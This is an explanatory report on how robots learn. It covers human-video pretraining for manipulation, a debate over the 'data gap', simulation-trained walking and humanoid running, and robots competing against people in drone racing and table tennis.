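Training on video worked better when it included hand motion. After training on 1,000 hours of video only to predict what came next, a network succeeded on 13% of attempts against unfamiliar backgrounds. Success rose to 35% when the network also had to predict the hand motion for half of the same video. The source collections define their axes differently, and in another comparison, converting them all to one coordinate system raised success from 43% to 52%.

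Hour for hour, human video was even more useful than robot recordings, except with only 100 hours of each, when the robot recordings were slightly ahead. After pretraining on 5,000 hours, policies succeeded against unfamiliar backgrounds 52% of the time with human data and 46% with robot data. Even 1,000 hours of human video beat 5,000 hours of robot recordings, probably because the human video was more varied. The full 5,000 hours covered 2,288 tasks in 2,953 places. A policy pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video needed only five demonstrations per task to beat one trained on 50 demonstrations without pretraining, so video can replace some teleoperation but not all of it.

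Pretraining on human video also helped real robot arms. Ma and colleagues tested four tasks, including folding a towel and tidying a desk, with ten attempts at each. Pretraining raised the average success rate from 57.5% to 87.5% in the familiar setting. When they changed the tablecloth or the lighting, the success rate was 2.5% (one in 40 attempts) without pretraining and 67.5% with it.

### The 100,000-year data gap

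To gauge how much data a general-purpose robot would need, Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, uses the models that handle language and pictures as a benchmark. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything they trained on. Reading the text alone would take nearly that long, since a training set of 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, contains about 11 trillion words, or some 86,000 years of reading at 250 words a minute. The largest teleoperated dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, he concludes, collecting as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT had would take 100,000 years.

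He doubts that the cheaper sources will fill the gap. He argues that simulation works for flying and walking but is unreliable for manipulation, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he does not expect anyone to recover precise finger and object motions from it any time soon.

The calculation assumes that collection stays at one year of data per year. The total would pass 100,000 years of data after about 17 years if the amount collected doubled annually, or after about six if it grew tenfold. Scale AI gathered its 100,000 hours of recordings, more than 11 years' worth, in a single year. The calculation also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, but nobody knows whether it needs more or less. A robot that starts from a model trained on web pictures and text already has part of what it needs.

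Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, are among those who expect the approach behind chatbots to produce humanoid surgeons, factory workers and butlers within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Goldberg accepts the premise of Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. But he disagrees with the optimists about when this will happen in robotics.

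The best evidence for the optimists is that performance has kept rising with the amount of data. Ma and colleagues varied the hours of human video while using the same 50 demonstrations per task.

| Hours of human video | Success, unfamiliar backgrounds | Success, with lighting, clutter and table height also varied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
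| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

The results roughly follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours:

success rate = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(hours).

Each tenfold increase in video added about nine percentage points in the first test and eight in the second. Success in the familiar scene stayed between 87% and 89%. Ma and colleagues also cite Dyna-2, a project that has extended pretraining to a million hours, or 114 years, and reports continued gains. These results count against Goldberg's dismissal of video, because the hand positions that Ma and colleagues extracted from internet clips helped even though they are only estimates.

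If the same line held, going from 43% to 90% in the harder test through more hours alone would take about six more tenfold increases, or some five million years of video, compared with Goldberg's 100,000 years. The extrapolation is too long to be a reliable forecast, but it shows how slowly performance improves when it rises with the logarithm of the hours.

Better methods have raised performance much faster, as they did with QT-Opt. In their final version, Ma and colleagues kept the 50,000 hours but added two wrist cameras, about 1,000 hours of human video with matching views, and more training on the robot demonstrations. Success on the harder test rose from 43% to 69%. Another model, which also learned from robot recordings and was given a picture of the goal, reached 85%.

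All of these figures come from simulated tasks. On real arms, the goal-picture model attempted 20 tasks without any demonstrations of them. It succeeded 20% of the time after pretraining on 14,600 hours of robot data, and 30.5% after adding 45,900 hours of human video. Other groups report mixed results, and some found little or no benefit from human video. He and Xu graded 185 papers that claim to transfer learning from one setting to another, and found no independent replication of any of the claims that met their definition.

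Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are general-purpose. Engineers would use conventional methods to make them reliable enough for a single job, then use their recordings to improve them and prepare them for similar jobs. He says Waymo's taxis already work this way, as do the package sorters of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's machines have collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is many times the size of the dataset in his calculation, and customers paid for the work that produced it. But all of the data comes from sorting packages, and the results with human video suggest that a general-purpose robot would learn more from a smaller collection covering thousands of different tasks.

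## How did robots learn to walk and run?

Goldberg doubts that robots can learn to handle objects in simulators, but he accepts that they can learn to walk there. Since 2019, training in simulation has enabled legged robots to progress from flat laboratory floors to forests, staircases and a half-marathon course.

### Why walking is hard to control

A robot arm on a bench has a fixed base to push against, but a walking robot can steady its body only through the forces between its feet and the ground. Reher and Ames (2020) point out in *Dynamic Walking* that these forces can push but not pull, and that friction limits how strongly they can act sideways. A robot that has leaned too far therefore can't pull itself back with its feet.

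The simplest model of walking treats the robot as a single mass at height *z* on a weightless leg. If the mass is a horizontal distance *x* from the point of support, gravity accelerates it further away at (*g*/*z*) · *x*. With *z* = 0.9 m, a mass that starts 1 cm off balance is 2.7 cm off after half a second and 14 cm off after a second. The robot therefore has to correct its balance many times a second, and even short delays in its motors matter.

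Each step also ends in a collision that stops the foot within milliseconds. The robot can't predict with certainty when the foot will land, how far the ground will give or whether the foot will slip.

### Planned footsteps and the zero-moment point

WABOT 1, a robot from Waseda University in the early 1970s, kept its centre of mass above its feet at all times, which ruled out any movement that relied on momentum. The *zero-moment point*, an idea that Miomir Vukobratović developed in the same period, allowed more. It is the point on the ground where the upward forces on the foot balance, so that they don't tip it in any direction:

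*p* = Σ *pᵢNᵢ* / Σ *Nᵢ*,

where *Nᵢ* is the upward force at contact point *pᵢ*. If the heel carries 300 N and the toe, 20 cm further forward, carries 100 N, the zero-moment point is 5 cm in front of the heel. The foot stays flat as long as this point is inside the area that the feet cover, including the space between them when both are down. If it reaches the edge, the foot starts to tip over.

In the single-mass model, the point also depends on the acceleration *a* of the body:

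*p* = *x* − (*z*/*g*) · *a*.

Engineers used this formula in reverse. They chose the footsteps, drew a path for the zero-moment point through them, and computed the body motion that would produce that path. *Capture Steps* (2020) calls this the most popular approach to two-legged walking. Honda's ASIMO and the Korean HUBO robots both used the zero-moment point.

The method prevents robots from accelerating quickly. If the body is directly above the middle of a 20 cm foot, the formula limits its acceleration to about 1.1 m/s² in either direction. People exceed such limits by rolling over their heels and toes, which the criterion does not allow. The method also works badly when only an edge or a corner of the foot touches the ground, and *LeggedWalking on Inclined Surfaces* (2023) notes that a robot relying on it alone will fall on slanted or irregular ground. The plan assumes that each foot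 lands where and when it should, so a floor a few centimetres lower than expected can make the robot fall, as happened in 2015.

A robot can recover from some pushes by changing where it steps. To come to rest, it must put its foot at the *capture point*, which lies ahead of its centre of mass by a distance of √(*z*/*g*) times the body's speed, where *z* is the height of the centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the centre of mass is about 0.9 m high and a push sets the robot moving at 0.5 m/s, it must step about 15 cm ahead.

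### Model-predictive control

With *model-predictive control*, the robot keeps recomputing its plan instead of following a fixed one. Each time, the computer uses a model of the robot to choose movements and contact forces for a short period ahead. It looks for those that achieve the goal while minimizing a quantity such as energy use, without exceeding the limits of the joints, motors and friction. The robot carries out the beginning of this plan, measures where it has ended up, and plans again.

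Wensing, Posa and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization-Based Control for Dynamic Legged Robots*, report that the full problem is still too hard to solve while the robot moves, largely because every contact changes the equations. Engineers commonly fix the order of footfalls in advance, which makes the equations smooth but requires someone to guess the right order. They also model the robot more simply, often as the single mass on a leg, but this rules out many of the motions the real robot could make.

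These methods worked. By 2022, Wensing and colleagues could report that legged robots walked reliably in ordinary conditions, and Boston Dynamics was selling its four-legged robot, Spot. But these controllers depend on an accurate model, and camera data is hard to fit into their equations. Skilled engineers could also spend months building and tuning a controller for a new movement.

### 2019: a network that imitates the motors

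In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues replaced the hand-built controller of ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, with a policy trained in simulation. ANYmal's rigid legs were easy to simulate, but its motors were harder because they drive the joints through springs and because several layers of software delay the commands.

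The team modelled all this from data instead of writing equations. They made the robot step about for less than four minutes and recorded each joint's speed, torque (turning force) and position error, which is its distance from the commanded position. Recording 12 joints 400 times a second gave more than a million examples. From these, a small network learned to predict a joint's torque from its position error and speed at that moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. Its typical error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for the usual assumption that motors carry out commands instantly and exactly.

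Hwangbo and colleagues put this network into the simulator and trained the walking policy by reinforcement learning on 30 versions of the robot with slightly different masses and dimensions. Training took about four hours on a desktop computer and covered a quarter of a billion simulated time steps. On the real robot, the policy followed speed commands more accurately than the best existing controller and used about 30% less torque. Another policy reached 1.5 m/s, beating ANYmal's previous speed record by 25%. A third got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions the team tried, including almost upside down.

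Policies trained without the motor network fell before completing a single step, whether training assumed that motors respond instantly or used a conventional motor model that the team had tuned for more than a week. The old and new controllers ran on the same robot, so better hardware can't explain the improvement. But the robot walked only on flat laboratory floors, and each skill needed a separate policy.

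### 2020: a teacher with perfect information

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, took ANYmal into forests, streams and snow without a camera. Snow, water and undergrowth hide the ground from cameras and lidar, so the policy relied on *proprioception*, the robot's sense of its own joint angles and body motion. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train such a policy in a reasonable time, because the policy had to learn to infer the shape of the ground from proprioception while also learning to walk.

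The team separated these two problems with *teacher-student training*:

1. Train a teacher policy in simulation by reinforcement learning. In addition to the robot's own readings *o*, give it *privileged information* *x*, which a simulator knows exactly and a real robot does not. Here *x* included the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces and the friction.
2. Have the teacher's network compress *x* into a short list of numbers, *l*_teacher, and combine this with *o* to choose an action, *a*_teacher.
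3. Create a student policy that never receives *x*. Its input is a history of the robot's recent readings, from which it produces its own list, *l*, and its own action, *a*.
4. Let the student control the simulated robot. In every situation it gets into, compute what the teacher would have produced.
5. Adjust the student to reduce (*a*_teacher − *a*)² + (*l*_teacher − *l*)².
6. Install the student on the real robot without further training.

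The student has to do the walking in step 4 because its mistakes put it in situations a skilled teacher would never get into, and it needs examples of how to recover from them. The second term in step 5 trains the student to work out what the ground is like from its recent readings. For example, if a leg stops moving forward when it should still be swinging, there is probably a step in the way. When the real robot caught a front foot on a 16.8 cm step, it responded with a reflex that nobody had programmed, raising that foot to as much as 22.5 cm on the next swing, compared with about 13 cm on flat ground.

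During training, the software also kept adjusting the simulated ground so that the policy could make progress 50% to 90% of the time. This avoided wasting practice on ground that was too easy or impossible to cross.

In the forest, ANYmal's previous controller often failed on loose branches, undergrowth and mud, while the new policy never did. The new policy also raised the robot's average speed from 0.20 m/s to 0.45 m/s on moss and 0.34 m/s in mud. In an underground DARPA contest, where nobody could touch the robots during a run, the policy controlled two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure.

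The policy had trained only on rigid simulated ground, yet it coped with mud, snow and plants, which simulators reproduce badly. For walking, a policy that detects problems and reacts to them can therefore make up for much of the realism a simulator lacks. The robot was still limited by its lack of vision. Lee and colleagues note that it would walk off a cliff if told to, and that it had to move conservatively because it felt its way with its legs.

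### 2021: thousands of robots on one chip

Lee and colleagues' policy took 12 hours to train, and policies that also sensed the terrain ahead took 80 to 120 hours. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues cut training time to less than 20 minutes for rough ground and less than four minutes for flat ground. They simulated 4,096 robots at once and ran both the simulator and the learning on a single graphics chip, which avoided the slow transfer of data between processors.

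Each robot practised for 24 time steps of 0.02 seconds between updates of the shared policy, which was updated 1,500 times. Each robot therefore practised for only 12 minutes, but together they completed 147 million time steps, or about 34 days of practice.

The robots progressed through levels, as in a video game. A robot that crossed its patch of ground moved up a level, and one that covered less than half the required distance moved down. On the stairs, the height of each step increased from 5 to 20 cm as the levels got harder. In simulation, the finished policy climbed and descended 20 cm stairs almost every time. The real ANYmal could also use stairs, but less reliably, because the map of the ground it built from lidar was inaccurate. The team therefore limited its speed to 0.6 m/s.

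Rudin and colleagues aimed for fast training rather than the most robust walker. Their main contribution was letting researchers test a new reward or robot in minutes. By comparison, they note that OpenAI's policy for turning a Rubik's cube in a robot hand took several months to train.

### Humanoids that copy human movement

A humanoid rewarded only for moving forward may flail its arms or drag a leg. Many researchers now have the robot imitate recorded human motion instead. They convert the recording into joint angles that suit the robot's proportions, then reward the policy for staying close to those angles without falling. *SONIC* (2025), a large project of this kind, released 142,220 recorded sequences from 522 actors.

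*SONIC-K1* (2026) adapted the method to a small humanoid using one graphics chip. In simulation, the policy completed 97.4% of 1,985 motions that were not in its training data. A motion counted as completed if the robot's body, hands and feet stayed within 25 cm of the right height. A version trained on only ten recordings completed 63.6%. Choosing the recordings well can matter more than having many. In *LIMMT* (2026), a policy trained on a selected tenth of the data did at least as well on a real robot as one trained on all of it, although its average lead of 7.5 percentage points equals three trials out of 40.

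Some of these policies are very reliable on simple movements. In *ECHO* (2026), a humanoid carried out four written commands, such as to walk forward and then squat, in all 80 real-world trials. Accuracy scores can be misleading, because a policy that falls early never reaches the hardest part of a motion and so may appear to track it closely. *Holosoma-Tracker* (2026) therefore reports errors together with success rates, and also tests on a real robot.

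### Obstacles seen through a camera

A policy that only tracks recorded motion can't adjust a robot's steps to a kerb. Several projects in 2026 trained policies that use the depth camera on the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom that is common in laboratories. The policy in *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) guides a robot over rough ground using depth images of only 32 by 18 pixels, which suggests that walking needs much less visual detail than grasping.

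People still make many of the decisions. In *Hiking in the Wild*, an operator sets the robot's speed and direction by remote control while the policy moves the joints. In *Deep Whole-body Parkour* (2026), the operator walks the robot to a rough starting point in front of an obstacle and triggers a manoeuvre. The policy in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), which runs on a different humanoid, switches between walking and vaulting by itself but still follows a speed command.

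The robot's camera often can't see the ground beneath its feet, so the policy has to use images from a moment earlier, which is especially important on narrow beams and stepping stones. In *Echo in the Steps*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved the G1's foot placement on such ground by giving its policy a memory that keeps the most useful parts of earlier depth images, but they describe agile movement over broken ground as an open challenge.

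### The Beijing races

In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing alongside human runners, and six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). The winning robot, Tien Kung Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes, fell once and needed three battery changes. *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that operators had to guide the robots throughout.

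More than 100 teams took part on April 19, 2026. The winning robot, Flash, navigated the course autonomously and finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of 57:20. It averaged about 7 m/s, more than three times the previous winner's speed. This is strong evidence that a humanoid can run fast for a long time on a prepared road, but it shows little about how humanoids handle rough ground or how the average entrant performed.

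The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing that August, had 2,056 robots, up from just over 500 the year before, according to *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (People's Daily Online, 2026). Tien Kung Omni won a 400-metre final in 45.66 seconds with its hands held near its face. Its engineers had designed a human-style arm swing, but reinforcement learning in simulation produced this posture instead. One of the engineers said in *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (Global Times, 2026) that fast arm swings can overheat the shoulder joints and use too much energy for the robot to last the distance. In a half-marathon, the hip joints are the most likely to overheat.

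Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) reported that robots at the Games still had plenty of mishaps. A robot can set a record in a single good run, so records don't measure how often robots fall.

### Walking to an object and picking it up

Most useful jobs for a humanoid involve its hands as well as its legs. In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 entirely in simulation to walk up to a bowl and lift it. Their policy outputs 15 numbers ten times a second. Four set the body's speed, turning and height. A separate walking controller, taken unchanged from the SONIC project, turns these four into leg movements. The other 11 control the waist, one arm and the gripper.

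The policy first imitated 150,000 simulated demonstrations from a scripted program that had information the policy lacked. Success in simulation rose from 40% with 5,000 demonstrations to 67% with 50,000, then stopped rising. The script worked in phases (reach, descend, close, lift) and tracked its current phase, but the policy had to infer the phase from camera images and joint readings taken at a single moment, so it often closed the gripper while the bowl was still out of reach. Lee and colleagues' student policy could recover hidden information from a history of readings. Rayyan and colleagues think a short history would probably have helped their policy too, but they didn't have the computing power to test this.

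The researchers instead used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for lifting the bowl and 0 otherwise. The policy learned to keep walking until the bowl was within reach.

| Test | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: grasp from nearby | 75% | 79% |
| Simulation: walk, then grasp | 67% | 83% |
| Real robot: grasp from nearby (22 trials) | 73% | 77% |
| Real robot: walk, then grasp (30 trials) | 57% | 73% |

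After reinforcement learning, the robot did about as well when it had to walk first as when it started beside the bowl, so most of the remaining failures probably come from the grasp. A version trained to fetch many kinds of object succeeded 62% of the time in simulation and was less robust on the real robot.

### Why walking came before handling objects

Better motors and sturdier robots helped with both walking and handling objects, so they can't fully explain why walking improved first. Walking also suits practice in simulation better than handling does, in three ways.

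A walking policy mainly has to predict how the robot's own body will behave. Engineers know the body's dimensions and can measure its motors, which Hwangbo and colleagues did in four minutes. A robot that handles objects, however, constantly encounters new shapes, weights and surfaces.

The ground is also simple to simulate. Rayyan and colleagues point out that a walking robot usually touches only the floor, and only with its feet, while handling objects involves more complicated contact and requires many simulated objects, which take a lot of work to make. Lee and colleagues' results in mud and snow show that even a crude simulation of the ground can be enough.

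Finally, a walking robot can usually correct a small error at the next step. If it halves its accumulated error before making each new error of 5 mm, the total never exceeds 10 mm, whereas ten uncorrected pushes, each off by 5 mm, could end 50 mm off. Feedback can help a gripper in the same way, but only until it knocks the object over or drops it. Walking also tolerates larger errors. Hwangbo and colleagues' robot missed its target speed by 0.14 m/s on average when its commands kept changing, which was still better than the previous controller. The gripper reaching for a chess knight, by comparison, had 4 mm to spare.

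Legged robots still have trouble where these advantages disappear. On stepping stones, a robot that misplaces a foot may not get another step to recover. A heavy load makes the robot's body different from the one its policy trained with. Rayyan and colleagues say their robot can't brace itself against a heavy load or widen its stance to reach further, because its walking controller never learned to work with the arm.

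## What happened when robots played physical games against people?

Drone racing and table tennis have clear winners, as chess does, but they also require a machine to see and move in real time, so they test how much harder a game becomes when it is physical. Since 2022, robots have beaten both drone-racing champions and ranked table-tennis professionals, although people still win some contests.

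### Drone racing

Racing drones are small aircraft with four propellers that fly through a series of gates, sometimes at more than 100 km/h. Human pilots steer them by remote control, wearing goggles that show the view from a camera on the drone, while autonomous drones have to navigate the course themselves.

The first autonomous racing drones were slow. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) gives the top speed at the 2016 contest as 0.6 m/s, slower than walking. In December 2019, the best autonomous drone took 11 seconds to fly a course in Texas that the professional pilot Gabriel Kocher completed in six, according to Fortune (2019).

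Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, was the first to beat champions. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how a neural network found the corners of the gates in the camera picture. Swift computed its position from these corners and a map of the track, and a Kalman filter combined the result with readings from its motion sensors. A policy trained in simulation then set the thrust and the rate of turn.

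To narrow the reality gap, the team flew the drone around the real track while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. They measured how much its position estimates and movements differed from those in the simulator, added these differences to the simulator, and trained the policy further.

Swift raced three human champions over three laps of a track with seven gates. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent's drone, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower.

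Part of Swift's advantage was its low *latency*, the delay between an event and the response to it. Swift's latency was 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. At 22 m/s, roughly its top speed, a drone travels 0.9 m in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 m in 220. Swift also had motion sensors, while the pilots sat on the ground and could not feel the drone accelerate. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

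Swift could not recover from a crash, and a change in lighting could make its vision fail. It also ignored its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind.

### Races on somebody else's track

DeGeurin (2026) points out in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that Swift had won only in a controlled laboratory setting. A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed much of that control. The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single camera, and barred teams from using motion capture or measuring the track precisely.

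MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, won the knockout tournament there by beating three human world champions in a row. Its best time for two laps through 11 gates was 16.56 seconds. Two of the human pilots, racing each other in a later heat, took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds. The official results list no finishing times for the three champions in their heats against MonoRace, or for MonoRace in the final, so they don't show how close the final was.

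The camera's direction shifted whenever a drone crashed or needed a repair, and the Delft team had to correct for this without motion capture. They flew a lap with one of their safer policies, computed where the gates should have appeared in each picture, and adjusted the assumed camera angles until the computed gates overlapped the ones in the pictures. In tests, this reduced errors of 2° to about 1° or less. The method requires knowing the exact size and shape of the gates.

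Faster policies were less reliable. The safest one, which took about 23 seconds to fly the course, completed 88% of its 43 flights. The one that won the separate time trial, in about 17 seconds, completed five of seven. Sharp turns caused both crashes by overloading the accelerometer. Bahnam and colleagues then had the software replace overloaded readings with predictions from a model of the drone, and the policy completed its remaining three flights. Another racing drone, described in *On Your Own* (2025), outperformed professional pilots in a hall with motion capture but was only "competitive" with a champion in a hall without it.

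In the next Abu Dhabi final, in January 2026, the human pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from the local Technology Innovation Institute by five races to four (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). The institute's drone had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds. The Delft drone was second, at 12.832, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* (2026). Kim often let the institute's drone take the lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the deciding race it clipped a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said the difference was that Kim had been able to recover from a fall.

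MonoRace also could not detect other drones, and in a 2025 race between four autonomous drones it flew into one it was about to lap. Only one of the four drones in a similar race in 2026 finished.

All these drones knew the layout of the track in advance. A 2026 contest called the AI Grand Prix did not tell teams where the gates would be. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, reports that at the semifinal in California, one team's drone set off at full speed and smashed into the first gate. A Czech team's drone looked for one gate at a time and flew through each cautiously, which one of its makers compared to a robot vacuum cleaner moving around a flat. The Czech team finished ninth out of 15 and qualified for the final.

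### DeepMind's table-tennis robot

Unlike a racing drone, which has to avoid touching anything, a table-tennis robot has to hit a ball that its opponent deliberately makes difficult to return. Engineers have held contests for table-tennis robots since 1983, mostly with simplified rules or equipment.

In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind robot against 29 people it had never played. It won 13 of the 29 matches, beating all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players but none of the most advanced. The robot was a six-jointed industrial arm on two sliding rails. Two cameras recorded the ball 125 times a second, and 20 motion-capture cameras followed the opponent's paddle.

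The robot had 17 policies for different kinds of stroke, all trained in simulation. Each time the opponent hit the ball, a controller chose one of them, using statistics on how well each had returned similar balls and how the match was going.

The team could simulate the ball's flight, but they also needed to know what shots people would play. They began with 40 minutes of human play and 480 balls from a throwing machine. From the recordings, they worked out the position, velocity and spin of each ball just after it was hit, which gave about 2,600 starting points for practice. They trained the policies to return these balls, let people play the robot, added the new shots and trained again. After seven rounds, with more than 50 opponents over three months, they had about 14,200 starting points for rallies, and performance was still improving.

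An earlier version had practised on random combinations of speed, direction and spin, many of which no player would produce. Practising on real players' shots worked much better. Unlike a chess program, which can train by playing against itself, this robot needed examples of human play.

The robot struggled most with spin. It could only classify serves as topspin, which makes the ball dip and then shoot forward off the table, or underspin, which makes it float and then slow down when it bounces. The team also failed to train a policy specifically for fast balls, because they had too few examples and the hardware was too slow.

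### How Ace sees the ball and learns to hit it

Sony AI started work on its own table-tennis robot, Ace, in 2020. Ace's arm has eight joints, two sliding and six rotating. Sony built the arm for the game, whereas DeepMind had used a standard industrial one.

A table tennis ball can travel at more than 20 m/s and spin more than 160 times a second, according to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*. Nine ordinary cameras around the court each take 200 pictures a second, and the computer combines their views to find the ball's position to within millimetres. The cameras are too slow to measure the fastest spin, because a ball spinning 160 times a second makes four fifths of a turn between pictures, which looks the same as one fifth of a turn backwards.

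Ace therefore has three *event cameras* as well, which record changes in brightness at each pixel and time them to within a fraction of a millisecond. Moving mirrors and telephoto lenses keep these cameras trained on the ball. As the ball turns, its printed logo moves across the picture, and the computer uses this movement to measure the spin up to 700 times a second.

Ace's whole system responds in 20.2 milliseconds, while elite players take about 230, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026). Locating the ball takes roughly half of Ace's response time. A ball hit at 20 m/s crosses the 2.74 m table in about 0.16 seconds, allowing for air resistance. A person standing close to the table therefore has to start moving before they can react to the shot, while Ace can track the first part of the ball's flight and keep correcting its swing.

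Sony trained Ace's strokes by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation. The policy received only the kind of sensor readings it would have in a match. A second network, the *critic*, estimated how much reward would follow from the policy's actions, and training made the policy favour actions that the critic rated highly. Like the teacher that trained the four-legged ANYmal, the critic received privileged information from the simulator, but it rated the policy's actions instead of supplying actions to copy. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, had not expected the critic to work on a real robot.

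The simulator had to predict how the ball flies, how it bounces off the table and how it leaves the racket. For each of these, the team combined a physical formula with a learned correction:

prediction = formula(*s*) + correction(*s*),

where *s* is the ball's position, velocity and spin. The formula supplies the general behaviour, and a model trained on recorded shots estimates the error that remains.

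Small errors in simulating air resistance matter because the ball is so light. At 20 m/s, air resistance is about five times the ball's weight. If a simulator overestimated it by 10%, the simulated ball would be about 4 cm behind the real one after crossing the table. When Ace began playing stronger opponents, Sony's engineers found that their model overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so real smashes flew further than simulated ones and some missed the table. Each improvement in the simulator made Ace a better player, which let the team record faster shots and improve the simulator again.

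### Ace against elite players and professionals

In April 2025, Ace played seven people under official rules with licensed umpires. Five were elite players with more than ten years' experience who trained for an average of 20 hours a week. The other two, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, were professionals. Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players and lost both against the professionals, taking one game from them, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), a summary of the paper in *Nature*.

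Ace won 16 points directly from its serves against the elite players, who together won eight from theirs. Sony AI (2026) reported that it returned more than 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians (about 72 turns) a second. It also returned balls that had clipped the net, which are rare and hard to simulate. In December 2025, it beat two more elite players and one of two professionals.

The team then roughly doubled the size of the policy's network and trained it on shots from stronger players. They fitted more powerful motors, removed over 4 kg from the base and cut the time needed to locate the ball to 8.5 milliseconds. They also added a reward for moving into position early. Between February and April 2026, Ace played best-of-three-game matches against eight professionals with current or recent world rankings. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the scores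 of every match, and the table's win counts come from those scores.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | February 17 | 3 of 3 | No |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | February 26 | 3 of 4 | No |
| Ono | 296 (men) | March 4 | 0 of 3 | No |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | March 18 | 2 of 2 | No |
| Okano | 179 (men) | March 18 | 2 of 2 | No |
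| Kihara | 13 (women) | March 25 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | March 25 | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | March 25 | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Hirano | 5 (women) | April 21 | 2 of 2 | Yes |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches. Sony describes five of the nine sessions as internal assessments, played by the official rules but without external umpires. This doesn't seem to have inflated Ace's results, since it won 10 of 14 matches in those sessions and 7 of 10 in the others.

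Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women but only four of ten against men. The scores therefore support Sony AI's conclusion that Ace can consistently outperform professionals, but only for women. Ono, whose best ranking was the lowest of the eight, won all three of his matches against Ace without losing a game. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Her estimate for men looks generous, since none of the men Ace played had ever ranked above 99th.

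The professionals hit the ball about as fast as Ace but put much more spin on it. Hirano thought men with stronger serves or more power could break through Ace's defence, though she said it made no mistakes in a steady rally.

All eight players were facing Ace for the first time, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do against people who had studied it. Ryuzaki lost his first match 11–3, 11–2 and then won the next two, possibly because he had found a weakness. Shiomi, the only player who had a second session, did worse in it.

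### Was it a fair contest?

John Billingsley, who helped start the robot contests in 1983, told the Associated Press that Sony had used "sledgehammer techniques". He argued that a player with two eyes could hardly compete with a machine that had cameras all around the court. *Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026), the same article, also quotes Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, as saying it would be easy to build a machine that hit the ball faster than anyone could return it. Sony had tried to keep Ace's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's so that the robot would have to win by playing well.

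Limiting the arm leaves the robot's cameras and latency unchanged, and Billingsley is right that these are large advantages. People also can't use some of their usual methods against a robot. Hirano said she normally judges what an opponent is expecting and whether they are discouraged, but could do neither with Ace.

Ace's tactics are simple. In 2026, its policy had nine skills, combining three kinds of spin with aiming left, middle or right, and the system varied them to stay unpredictable. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says that most of the learning concerned how to hit the ball and that tactics and strategy could still improve. Ace wins mostly by seeing, moving and hitting well, the parts of a game that Deep Blue left to people.

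### What the engineers made easier

Ace could practise in a useful simulator because table tennis involves one standard ball. Nine numbers describe all that matters about its motion, three each for position, velocity and spin, while the towel in the earlier example needed 2,883 for its position alone. The ball also looks the same from every side apart from the logo, and it doesn't bend much or get hidden behind other objects. Drone racing similarly uses gates of a standard size, and the Czech drone's slow flight suggests how much the others gained from knowing where the gates were.

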